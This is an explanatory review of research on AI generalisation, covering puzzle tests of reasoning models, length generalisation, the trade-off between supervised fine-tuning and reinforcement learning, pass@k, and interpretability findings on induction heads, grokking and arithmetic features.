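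Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 nearly always wrote a correct one in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for precise figures. The procedure appears only once in such a program, so the program is the same length for 15 disks as for three. The models therefore had the procedure in some form, but they may have recalled it, since the program is a standard exercise in programming textbooks. Shojaee and colleagues excluded programs for this reason, and compared using one to answering an integration exam with software.

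### Replications and newer models

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. The model still broke down at around eight disks, so output limits were at most part of the cause. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks. Most of these attempts contained no illegal moves, but the copies moved disks back and forth without reaching the goal.

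The river crossing puzzle gave a very different result. When the test included only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably moved 100 pairs across in a boat that held four people. The hardest versions had only four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

The number of moves therefore can't be the main thing that makes that puzzle difficult. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Everyone stays with their partner, so no crossing breaks the rules, and repeating the routine takes 100 pairs across in 197 trips. With a boat for three, few sequences work, so the player has to search for one. Gemini handled the long, repetitive solution better than the short one that was hard to find.

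In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's. They gave the rules in the prompt and asked for the complete solution rather than a program. Each puzzle had at least five levels of difficulty.

| Puzzle | Results at the harder levels |
|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 4 |
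| Measuring water with two jugs | Only Gemini 3 Pro solved level 4, and no model solved level 5 |
| Logic formulas | GPT-5 Pro solved every level up to 6, while most models failed from level 3 |
| Checkers | GPT-5 Pro lasted longest, but every model had failed by levels 5–6 |
| River crossing | Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro did much better than the rest |
| Rubik's cube | Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 6 |

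GPT-5 Pro was the best model on logic formulas but failed level 4 of the Tower of Hanoi, so doing well on one puzzle did not reliably mean doing well on another. All six models in the study predate GPT-6 Astra, and current models may fail only at larger puzzle sizes. Models could already solve the Tower of Hanoi easily in 2025 using a program.

Utsho and colleagues argue that a model with a real procedure should get worse gradually as puzzles grow, and that a sudden collapse points to superficial pattern matching. This conflicts with their assumption that errors accumulate over the moves. A model that follows the correct procedure throughout, with 99.9% accuracy per move, will solve 77% of puzzles with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with 12, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A sudden collapse is therefore compatible with both a real procedure and pattern matching.

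### Why procedures fail at new lengths

Length generalisation means handling inputs or solutions longer than those in training, or sometimes shorter. The recurrent networks that Lake and Baroni trained on short commands failed at it in 2017, and the DataAlchemy models failed with a single extra letter. Errors can hardly accumulate over one extra letter, so the failure must have another cause.

One likely cause is how a transformer tracks order. It attaches position information to each piece of text and learns which positions to use when it produces the next piece. If every training string has four letters, the model never learns to use a fifth position, and it can get every training answer right by always stopping after four letters. A rule such as "continue to the end of the string" would work at any length, but nothing in the training data favours it over stopping after four letters.

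Zhao and colleagues found that padding short training texts with blanks to a standard length did not help models handle new lengths, but joining texts together and cutting them into segments did. They explain that the segments exposed the model to a range of lengths. More variety had also helped with new combinations of verbs and phrases.

Another remedy is to build the task's structure into the position information, for example by marking which digits of two numbers belong in the same column. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cho and colleagues in which this produced strong length generalisation in arithmetic. But someone must know the structure in advance, so part of the model's success is due to the designer.

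Training on more examples of the procedure can also help with the longest problems. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) trained transformers to solve block-stacking puzzles. A model trained on ten examples solved at least 92% of puzzles at every size from 6 to 23 but none at size 39. A model trained on 30 examples solved all of them. The ten-example model's failure on large puzzles would have been hard to predict from its scores on medium-sized ones.

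### Having a procedure and carrying it out

A model may fail a long puzzle because it lacks a procedure for solving it or makes a mistake while following one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that tests only the second possibility. The prompt contains a list of common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning and no knowledge beyond what the prompt provides.

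Most of the models were almost perfect on the first step, but without a chain of thought even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, was wrong more than half the time within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the smaller ones could already do each step. In a separate test of how many steps a model could complete in one response, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without a chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

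The models' accuracy also fell from one turn to the next. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. When the record had no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, and it fell further as they inserted more wrong totals. Apparently, a model trained to continue text consistently with what came before will follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models were just as prone to this, but reasoning models were not.

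Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models Apple tested knew the right plan for the Tower of Hanoi, since they began by following it, but made errors in carrying it out. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this with a version of the puzzle in which the ten disks have shuffled labels, so that a model can't recite a memorised list of moves. Accuracy collapsed as the number of requested moves grew, following the curve that the paper predicts from small random errors. This would also explain why including the procedure in Apple's prompts did not help, since the models would already have known it.

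One of Apple's observations does not fit a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but with 12 disks it made a mistake before move 50. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve the puzzle for ten, so if the error rate were constant, the first mistake should come equally late in both, apart from chance. The larger puzzle seems to have changed how the model worked from the start. The model may have shortened its reasoning, which would fit both Lawsen's example of an abbreviated answer and Apple's finding that models write less as puzzles approach the difficulty at which accuracy collapses.

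Researchers can distinguish these explanations by checking individual moves, but not from the final score. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and requires them to write the resulting position after every move. A model that chooses the right move but records the wrong position has made an execution error, while one that records positions correctly but chooses a move the strategy rules out has failed to apply the strategy. Researchers can also remove the effect of earlier mistakes by giving the model a correct position from the middle of the puzzle and asking for a single move.

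By this standard, the DataAlchemy models lacked the general procedure. They carried out F1 without error but went wrong at the second of two steps, where their errors always followed the training pattern. The failure on the river crossing with three pairs is also hard to blame on execution, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four moves but could make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. The two copies of Gemini that moved disks back and forth carried out legal moves correctly but had no working plan for reaching the goal.

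## Does training on one kind of task improve another?

Training a model on one task may improve its performance on another, make no difference, or make it worse. Researchers test this by comparing a model's scores on one task before and after training it on a different one. The outcome depends partly on how similar the tasks are and partly on whether the model learns from worked solutions or from trial and error.

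### Copying solutions and rewarding answers

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce worked solutions that a person or another model wrote. For a problem x whose solution consists of the tokens y₁ to y_T, training reduces the sum

−[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})]

The sum is small when the model gives every token of the solution a high probability. The model therefore has to match the wording of the solution as well as its reasoning.

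In RL, the model writes its own solutions, and in the studies below a program usually checks only the result. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. If r is an attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, the attempt gets the weight

(r − μ) / σ

Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of eight attempts are correct. Then μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, they all have the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

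RL should disturb a model's other skills less than SFT does, because the model learns from its own attempts. Training then mainly changes how often it writes things it could already write. SFT trains the model to imitate someone else's text, including phrasing that has nothing to do with the answer. Developers also often add a penalty to RL that keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones.

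### Changed card values and directions

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on a card game and a navigation task, using Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that reads text and images. In the card game, the model has to make 24 from the values of four cards, using each card once. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt gave these new values. For example, a king, a queen and two twos give 10 + 10 + 2 + 2 = 24 under the training rule. Under the new rule that sum is 29, so the model needs a different solution, such as 13 + 12 − 2 ÷ 2.

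In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It learned to give its moves as compass directions, such as "northeast", and then had to give relative ones, such as "slightly left", in the test. Chu and colleagues also changed what the model saw while keeping the rules the same, replacing black suits with red ones and New York streets with those of other cities. SFT and RL started from the same lightly fine-tuned model and used the same amount of computing.

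| Task | What changed | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | Card values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | Card values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | Kind of direction | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | Kind of direction | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card game, images | Colour of the suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation, images | City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

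SFT lowered the score in every row, and RL raised it. For the changed directions, the figures are the share of correct steps, not of completed routes. A score of 1.3% is so low that the model was probably still applying the training rule. Chu and colleagues also observed this in a model that had received too much SFT.

The paper's title is more sweeping than these results. RL raised the score on the text version of the card game by only 3.5 points, and the model still failed 85% of the time. RL also needed some SFT first, because the original model's answers rambled so much that the checker found nothing to reward. After too much SFT, RL could not restore the lost ability. The gain also depended on how many times the model could have its answer checked and then revise it. RL improved the score under the new card values by 0.48 points with one check and by 5.99 with ten.

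The choice of training examples may explain part of SFT's poor results. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that read images and text, proposes filtering the training data to narrow the gap between SFT and RL. It also cites evidence that fairly small models can do at least as well with SFT as with RL if the worked solutions come from a stronger model.

### From mathematics to other subjects

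The tasks in that experiment stayed much the same apart from one change. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether training in mathematics helps with very different tasks. They first compared more than 20 open models that did well in mathematics. Those trained with RL carried their gains over to other subjects more consistently than those trained with SFT, but the models also differed in size, design and training data.

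For a fairer comparison, Huan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same roughly 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned from correct solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and another through reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers.

| Test | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
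| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

SFT and RL taught the model about the same amount of mathematics, but SFT damaged its ability to hold a conversation and follow instructions, while RL preserved or improved these abilities. The gain in programming is good evidence of transfer from RL, because the training contained only mathematics and the SFT copy got worse at it.

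Some of the other gains may have little to do with mathematics. A model that has only been pretrained often fails to give its answer in the format a test requires, and both kinds of training may have fixed this. That would explain why the planning score rose from 10.7 to more than 65 with both methods.

Low starting scores also distort Huan and colleagues' "transferability index". For each test they divide the gain by the starting score, average these ratios over a group of tests, and express the average as a percentage of the same figure for mathematics. On the four tests that need little reasoning, the index is +29.3 for RL and −41.2 for SFT. But RL's rise on CoQA from 10.0 to 28.2 counts as a gain of 182%, and without that test its index would be only about 5. So RL mostly preserved these abilities rather than improving them much.

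Huan and colleagues also measured how far training had moved each model's predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. On instruction-following prompts, it was 0.019 for the RL model and 0.283 for a second SFT model trained on shorter solutions. When asked to write a resignation email, an SFT model ranked 158 tokens in its reply, including "Wait" and "Alternatively", markedly differently from the original model. The RL model did so for 14 tokens. The SFT model had apparently learned to deliberate even when writing a short email.

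A second measure, the change in the models' internal activity, fits this explanation less well. On the tests that need little reasoning, the average change was 36.9 for RL and 38.2 for SFT on long solutions, although the two copies' scores were far apart.

The experiment also leaves open why RL did less damage. The SFT copy learned from another model's text, while the RL copy learned from its own, so the difference could come from the source of the solutions rather than the use of rewards. Training a third copy on its own correct solutions would help separate the two explanations.

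### Harder problems, combined skills and new strategies

Mathematics involves many skills, and a model may transfer some better than others. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses 40 programs that generate problems of known types and difficulty. It distinguishes three kinds of generalisation, following the philosopher Margaret Boden's work on creativity.

Exploratory generalisation means using the same method on a harder problem. For example, the model practises counting the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon, and is then tested on a twelve-sided figure.

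In the compositional tests, the model learns to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and to find the roots of a polynomial. It then has to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factorise as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.

Transformative generalisation requires a different approach from the one used in training. In training, the model might count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. It can count the words with one, two and three c's separately and add the results, which gives 30 + 60 + 40 = 130. The test asks for the number of n-letter words from three letters when each letter is available n − 1 times. Going through the cases is impractical for a general n, but subtraction gives a short solution. There would be 3ⁿ words if each letter were unlimited, and only the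 three words that repeat a single letter use too many copies, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen models on each kind of problem. The models improved notably on harder problems of the same type, though mostly up to medium difficulty. They improved little on problems that combined skills and hardly at all on problems that needed a new strategy.

These were open models from mid-2025, each trained on a narrow set of problems, so the result doesn't establish a limit for current systems. GPT-6 Astra used matrices in a problem about sums of whole numbers, which is at least as large a change of approach. But outsiders can't tell whether Astra learned to make such changes by practising on other problems.

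### Does RL add skills or make existing ones more reliable?

A model that solves more problems after RL may have learned something new, or it may have become more reliable at something it could already do occasionally. Researchers try to tell these possibilities apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

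Suppose a test has two problems. Before RL, a model solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After RL, it solves A on 80% of attempts and never solves B. Its average score on the test rises from 11% to 40%.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 40% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The RL-trained model does much better than the original model on a single attempt, but the original overtakes it given enough attempts, because after RL the model no longer finds a correct solution that the original occasionally found.

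Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights and Llama-3.1-8B with versions trained by reinforcement learning (RL). The RL versions did better on a single attempt, but the originals overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-weight model solved about 9% more problems than the RL version when each had 128 attempts per problem. The pattern also held in programming and in mathematics with images. In one training run, the score on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

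An original model might reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by luck if it has hundreds of tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. The original model solved 25 of the hardest problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. The RL version had at least one soundly reasoned attempt for 23 of 25. Luck is an even less plausible explanation in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

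Yue and colleagues conclude that RL as practised in early 2025 did not add new ways of reasoning. Distillation, which is SFT on solutions by a stronger model, gave a different result. A distilled Qwen model scored well above the original model at every number of attempts, so it had apparently learned methods that the original lacked.

Fu and Liu found partial support for this view when they trained models to handle new combinations of known parts. On SCAN's long commands, Llama-3.1-8B scored 11.0% on a single attempt after SFT and 23.9% after further RL. With ten attempts, it scored 23.8% before RL and 24.4% after. RL let the model solve in one attempt about as many commands as it had previously solved in ten, but with ten attempts it solved hardly any more than before. The gains were largest for commands that required 24 to 26 actions, only slightly more than the maximum of 22 in training.

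Fu and Liu's analysis suggests how RL improves reliability. On two other tests, the SFT models' wrong answers contained more of the three-token sequences common in training than the RL models' wrong answers did. The SFT model often produced correct answers among its attempts, but familiar patterns tended to be more likely. RL raised the probability of the correct answers.

### Learning f(g(x)) from f(x) and g(x)

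The opposing view is that combining old skills can amount to a new one. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used RL to train models on functions that transform strings of letters. According to He and colleagues, the result shows that RL can teach models to nest such functions, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next.

Suppose g doubles the last letter of a word and f reverses the word. Then g turns "cat" into "catt", and f turns that into "ttac". Applying f first gives "tacc". A model that has learned both functions still has to apply them in the right order and keep track of the intermediate word.

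Greater reliability can look like a new skill here. Suppose a model gets each step of a chain right half the time, and the steps are independent. It completes a 20-step chain about once in a million attempts, so 1,024 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If RL raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the model completes 36% of such chains. It can now solve problems that it practically never solved before, without having learned any new step.

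In this example, RL could not begin with chains of 20, because every attempt would fail and earn the same reward. With chains of three, the untrained model would succeed once in eight attempts, which is enough to start learning. Developers could then lengthen the chains as the model improves. An ordering of training tasks is called a curriculum. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disagrees with Yue and colleagues.

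Yue and colleagues do not rule out such results. They did not test whether much longer RL would take a model beyond its original range, and they suggest that training over many turns in an environment might do so. They also accept that pass@k becomes meaningless when k is astronomically large, because generating tokens at random would eventually produce every proof.

Even at realistic values, the measure is a poor guide to how useful a model is in practice. Someone who can't check 256 answers gains nothing if one of them is right. For that person, a rise from 2% to 80% in single-attempt success matters much more than whether the model already had the skill.

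### Practising steps and practising combinations

He and colleagues tested whether a model trained on individual steps can combine them. Using data-structure tasks, they trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with RL on single insertions and deletions, and another on whole sequences of them. Training on single operations often improved performance on those operations but gave little or no reliable improvement on sequences. Training on sequences improved performance on sequences and usually on single operations too. The same pattern held for OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and in a small trial in which a model had to call other programs to answer requests.

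Their mathematical explanation starts from ε, the model's error rate on the single operations it practised. The chance that it fails a sequence is at most

C · ε

where C depends on how well the practice covered the situations that arise in the sequence. For a sequence of T operations, C is at least T. It becomes much larger when sequences contain many situations that are rare in the practice.

A model can do well on single operations and still fail at most sequences of them. Suppose that one situation, such as deleting an item just after inserting another, makes up 1% of the single operations in training but 10% of the steps in a sequence. A model that always fails in this situation, and only in this one, scores 99% on single operations. If the steps are independent, it fails 88% of 20-step sequences, since 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88. Transfer from sequences to single operations is easier, because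 every sequence begins with a single operation. If a mistake in the first step ruins the result, a model that usually completes sequences must usually get that step right.

He and colleagues also trained a model by SFT on step-by-step solutions generated from templates. It did well on sequences of the trained length but much worse on longer ones, where the RL model held up better. Chu and colleagues found a similar pattern when the rules changed. The templates showed every step, so missing steps can't explain SFT's failure.

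RL on whole sequences did not help much when the new task needed an operation that training had left out. A binary search tree stores smaller values to the left of each point and larger ones to the right, so with 5 at the top, 3 goes left and 8 goes right. A KD-tree does something similar for points with several coordinates, but building one requires splitting a set of points along one coordinate at a time. He et al. trained a model to build binary search trees and then tested it on KD-trees with two coordinates. Its accuracy rose only slightly, while training on KD-trees themselves raised it much more, which shows that the model could learn the task.

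Transfer was also weak when the operations stayed the same but the description changed. One test presented the search tree as a list of patients booking appointments at a clinic, and another presented a network as planets linked by tunnels. Training improved the model's performance on these stories only modestly. The model apparently had the necessary operations but had trouble recognising the practised problem. Changing the shape of the trees while keeping the usual description did less harm. The trained model still beat the original on trees that were more balanced or more lopsided than those in training, though its advantage was smaller on the lopsided ones.

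### Where the results agree and conflict

In these studies, training transfers best when the model has practised both the steps that the new task uses and how to combine them. This explains the gains on larger polygons and longer sequences, and the small gains on KD-trees and on problems that need a new strategy. Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of common elements also predicts this pattern. The transfer from mathematics to programming in Huan and colleagues' experiment seems to go further, but both subjects require working in steps and checking intermediate results.

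Sun and colleagues' poor results on combined skills appear to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' success in teaching composition. The asymmetry that He and colleagues found probably explains the difference, because Sun and colleagues' models practised each skill in isolation, and such training transferred badly to sequences. Sun and colleagues' combined problems also required the model to work out how two methods fit together, whereas the notation f(g(x)) in Yuan and colleagues' problems shows the order.

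SFT widened the range of problems a model could solve in Yue and colleagues' experiment but damaged skills in two others. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because SFT can improve one skill and damage another in the same model. Huan and colleagues' SFT copy quadrupled its score in competition mathematics but lost more than a third of its score for following instructions. Yue and colleagues tested their distilled model on mathematics, so they would not have detected such losses in other skills.

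Whether RL narrows what a model can do is harder to settle. Fu and Liu saw no narrowing, but they stopped at ten attempts, and the original models in Yue and colleagues' study often needed more than that to overtake the RL-trained ones. Fu and Liu also compared RL with an SFT model rather than with the model before any fine-tuning. Huan and colleagues reported accuracy without a pass@k comparison, so their RL model's gain in programming could reflect a new skill or more reliable use of an old one. Giving the original model several hundred attempts at the same programming problems would help show which.

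## What happens inside a model when it generalises?

Testing a model on a problem several hundred times shows how often it succeeds, but not how it reaches its answers. Suppose one program adds numbers column by column and another looks up each sum in a table. The whole numbers from 0 to 99 form only 10,000 ordered pairs, so the table can include every sum, and both programs will then get full marks on any test in that range.

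Testing larger numbers would distinguish these two programs. But a neural network may have learned something in between, such as a procedure that works only on inputs resembling its training data. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore study the network's computation directly. They look for the parts that are active during a task, then change or remove them to see whether the answer changes.

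### A puzzle model that fails on easy boards

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) gives a small example of such an in-between case. In the 15 puzzle, a player slides numbered tiles around a 4 × 4 grid until they are in order. Bhatia trained a transformer from scratch on solutions to a million randomly scrambled boards. Each solution listed the starting board, then the tile moved at each step, then an end marker.

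The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new boards. It can't have memorised them, because the puzzle has over ten trillion arrangements. Yet it failed on a board one move from the solution and on a board already solved. In both cases it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that was stuck. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

Bhatia explains that easy starting boards were missing from the training data. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million random starting boards probably included none. But every training solution passes through nearly solved boards, and the model usually handles them correctly when it reaches them by its own moves, even though it fails when it starts from them. If the model chose its moves using only the current positions of the tiles, it would treat both cases alike, so its procedure must also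 depend on how the puzzle began or how many moves it has made.

### How an induction head copies a pattern

Researchers understand some generalising mechanisms well enough to describe them step by step. One of the simplest involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. Suppose a text introduces someone called Vorlin Tesk and later repeats "Vorlin". If each name is a single token, two heads in different layers can predict "Tesk" as follows.

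1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Tesk" now also holds the information that "Vorlin" came just before.
2. At the second "Vorlin", a head in a later layer compares the current token with the information at earlier positions and finds the match at "Tesk".
3. That head copies "Tesk" forward, which makes it the likely next token.

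Transformer language models can continue a repeated sequence by using two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head records, at each position, which token came before. The later head, called an induction head, uses this record to find what followed the current token when it last appeared, and predicts the same token again. These steps depend on whether two tokens match, not on which tokens they are, so they also work for names that never occurred together in training.

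*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (Song, Xu and Zhong, 2024) tracks the development of this mechanism in small transformers. Each training text had 64 random tokens, including a segment of 10 to 19 tokens that appeared twice. Some tokens were much more common than others. In the out-of-distribution test, all tokens were equally common and the repeated segment had 25 tokens.

A two-layer transformer at first learned only which tokens were common, which helped on texts like those in training but not on the new ones. After about 2,000 training steps, its errors on both kinds of text fell sharply. At the same time, the information its first layer passed on became aligned with what its second layer used for matching. A one-layer transformer only learned to guess common tokens, because it had no second layer to search what the first had copied.

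Even with two layers, the model needed varied training data. When the repeated segments came from a fixed set of fewer than 740, it did not learn the general rule within 20,000 steps. If the set was small enough, it memorised the segments and made few errors on texts like those in training, so it would have scored well on an ordinary test without having learned to copy.

Song and colleagues also looked for induction heads in eight pretrained language models with roughly 7 to 11 billion weights, and switched off the 50 strongest in each. In one task, the prompt gave examples of objects labelled as sports, plants or animals, and the model had to label another object. Without these heads, accuracy fell only slightly when the labels were ordinary words, but considerably when they were arbitrary symbols. Switching off 50 random heads had much less effect. Song and colleagues suggest that the models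 relied on memorised facts for the ordinary labels, but also needed copying for the symbols. If so, the same model may solve familiar and unfamiliar versions of a task in different ways.

They repeated the test on two larger models, using the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and a version of them that replaced names and objects with symbols such as "@%". The models wrote out their reasoning in both cases.

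| Model | Problems | All heads working | 250 random heads off | 250 induction heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Original | 59% | 50% | 1% |
| Llama 2 70B | With symbols | 87% | 76% | 10% |
| Llama 3 70B | Original | 89% | 87% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | With symbols | 96% | 94% | 51% |

The symbol version came from only 12 problem templates, which may be why its scores were higher to begin with. This time scores on the familiar problems fell too, perhaps because a model has to copy earlier results into later steps of its chain of thought. The experiment shows that these models needed induction heads for such problems, but besides copying, a model also has to choose the right operations.

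### Why some facts combine and others don't

An induction head works on material in the prompt. Combining facts stored in a model's weights is harder. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found this in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, using transformers they trained from scratch on artificial facts. In their illustration, a model that knows that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 has to complete "Barack's wife was born in" without writing "Michelle" first.

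Wang and colleagues trained a model on all the basic facts, but left 5% of them out of the two-step examples. After about 14,000 training steps, the model was over 99% accurate on its training data, yet it got at most 9.2% of new two-step questions right. After about 50 times as many steps, it was almost perfect on new combinations of facts that it had seen in other combinations, a late improvement that researchers call grokking. It scored zero on two-step questions about the 5% of facts it had only seen singly, even after two million training steps.

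The result was different for comparison, where the model learned facts such as two people's ages and then had to say who was younger. After long training, it also succeeded with facts that had never been part of a comparison in training.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues replaced the internal activity at one point in the network with the activity from a different question and checked whether the answer changed. In the two-step task, the lower layers looked up the first fact, that Barack's wife is Michelle, and the upper layers then looked up Michelle's year of birth. Information moves only upwards through the layers while a transformer computes a token, so the upper layers need their own copy of the second fact. If a fact never serves as a second step during training, storing that copy doesn't improve the model's training performance.

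In a comparison, neither fact depends on the other. The lower layers look up both ages at the same time, and the upper layers compare them. The model needs to store each fact in only one place, so a fact it has learned in isolation is already stored where the comparison uses it.

Two further results support this explanation. When the model failed on two-step questions, its middle layers still contained the right intermediate person, so the first look-up had worked. A version of the transformer whose layers shared weights did better on these questions, as one would expect if the facts had been missing from the upper layers. A chain of thought can also avoid the problem, because once the model has written "Michelle", it can start the second look-up from the lowest layer.

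Wang and colleagues also explain why the general solution appears at all. Let N be the number of basic facts that take part in two-step training examples, and φ the number of such examples per basic fact. Memorising everything requires storing

N + φN

facts, while the general solution needs at most two copies of each basic fact, or 2N. In the main experiment φ was 7.2, so memorising took 8.2N. Training included a penalty on large weights, which favours the cheaper solution in the long run. Raising φ made the model generalise sooner, whereas adding more facts at the same φ made no such difference. Redhardt and colleagues had proved that a compact solution can exist when parts combine in many ways, and this experiment suggests what leads training to find one.

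*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) questions part of this account. It studied transformers whose layers share weights and found that, on familiar data, they followed the same reasoning path before and after grokking. Grokking fitted memorised facts into this existing structure. Some models also grokked without this general mechanism, and others had the mechanism without grokking. A late jump in test scores is therefore not a reliable sign that a model has changed from memorising to reasoning. However, the designs differ from Wang and colleagues', so the result does not directly refute their explanation of their own models.

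### One addition mechanism in several contexts

In 2025, Anthropic traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, to see whether large models reuse a general mechanism in different circumstances. It broke the model's activity down into features, which are recurring patterns that each respond to something recognisable. According to a review of the paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, one feature responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, and makes an answer ending in 5 more likely. It is active for 36 + 59, and also when the model works out the year in a citation or fills in a value in a spreadsheet.

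This is good evidence of reuse, because citations and spreadsheets look nothing like a written sum. It also shows that the same mechanism can include both a rule and stored cases. The review compares the features to a memorised table. A table of last digits needs only 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, and works for whole numbers of any length. But it works only in base ten. In base nine, 27 + 35 ends in 3 rather than 2, so a model that relied on the table would have to override it.

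In 2026, Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, reported a similar mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. It found that the model uses the same part of layer 18 for ordinary sums and for questions about weekdays and months. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February.

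The model represents each number by its position on several circles. Each position corresponds to the remainder after division by a number such as 2, 5, 10 or 100, much as a clock shows the remainder after dividing the hours by 12. To add 8 and 6, the model adds them on each circle separately.

| Divide by | Remainder of 8 | Remainder of 6 | Remainder of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
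| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 100 | 8 | 6 | 14 |

The circle for 100 would be enough by itself if it were exact, but Goodfire thinks the model reads large circles imprecisely and the small ones help it distinguish neighbouring numbers. An earlier paper, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, also found that models estimate the size of a sum and work out its remainders separately, and that pretraining was crucial for this.

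To check that the model uses the circles, Goodfire changed the result of the addition while the model answered a question about months, and the predicted month changed with it. They had to make the signal many times stronger than it normally is, so they call their account "compelling, but incomplete". They suggest that the mechanism arose because a model has a limited number of weights, which favours reusing them for related tasks. Wang and colleagues make a similar argument about storing facts.

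### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model can also predict accurately using a mechanism that is of little use elsewhere. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the history of astronomy. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to many other problems.

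Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the simulated orbits of ten million solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new solar systems almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

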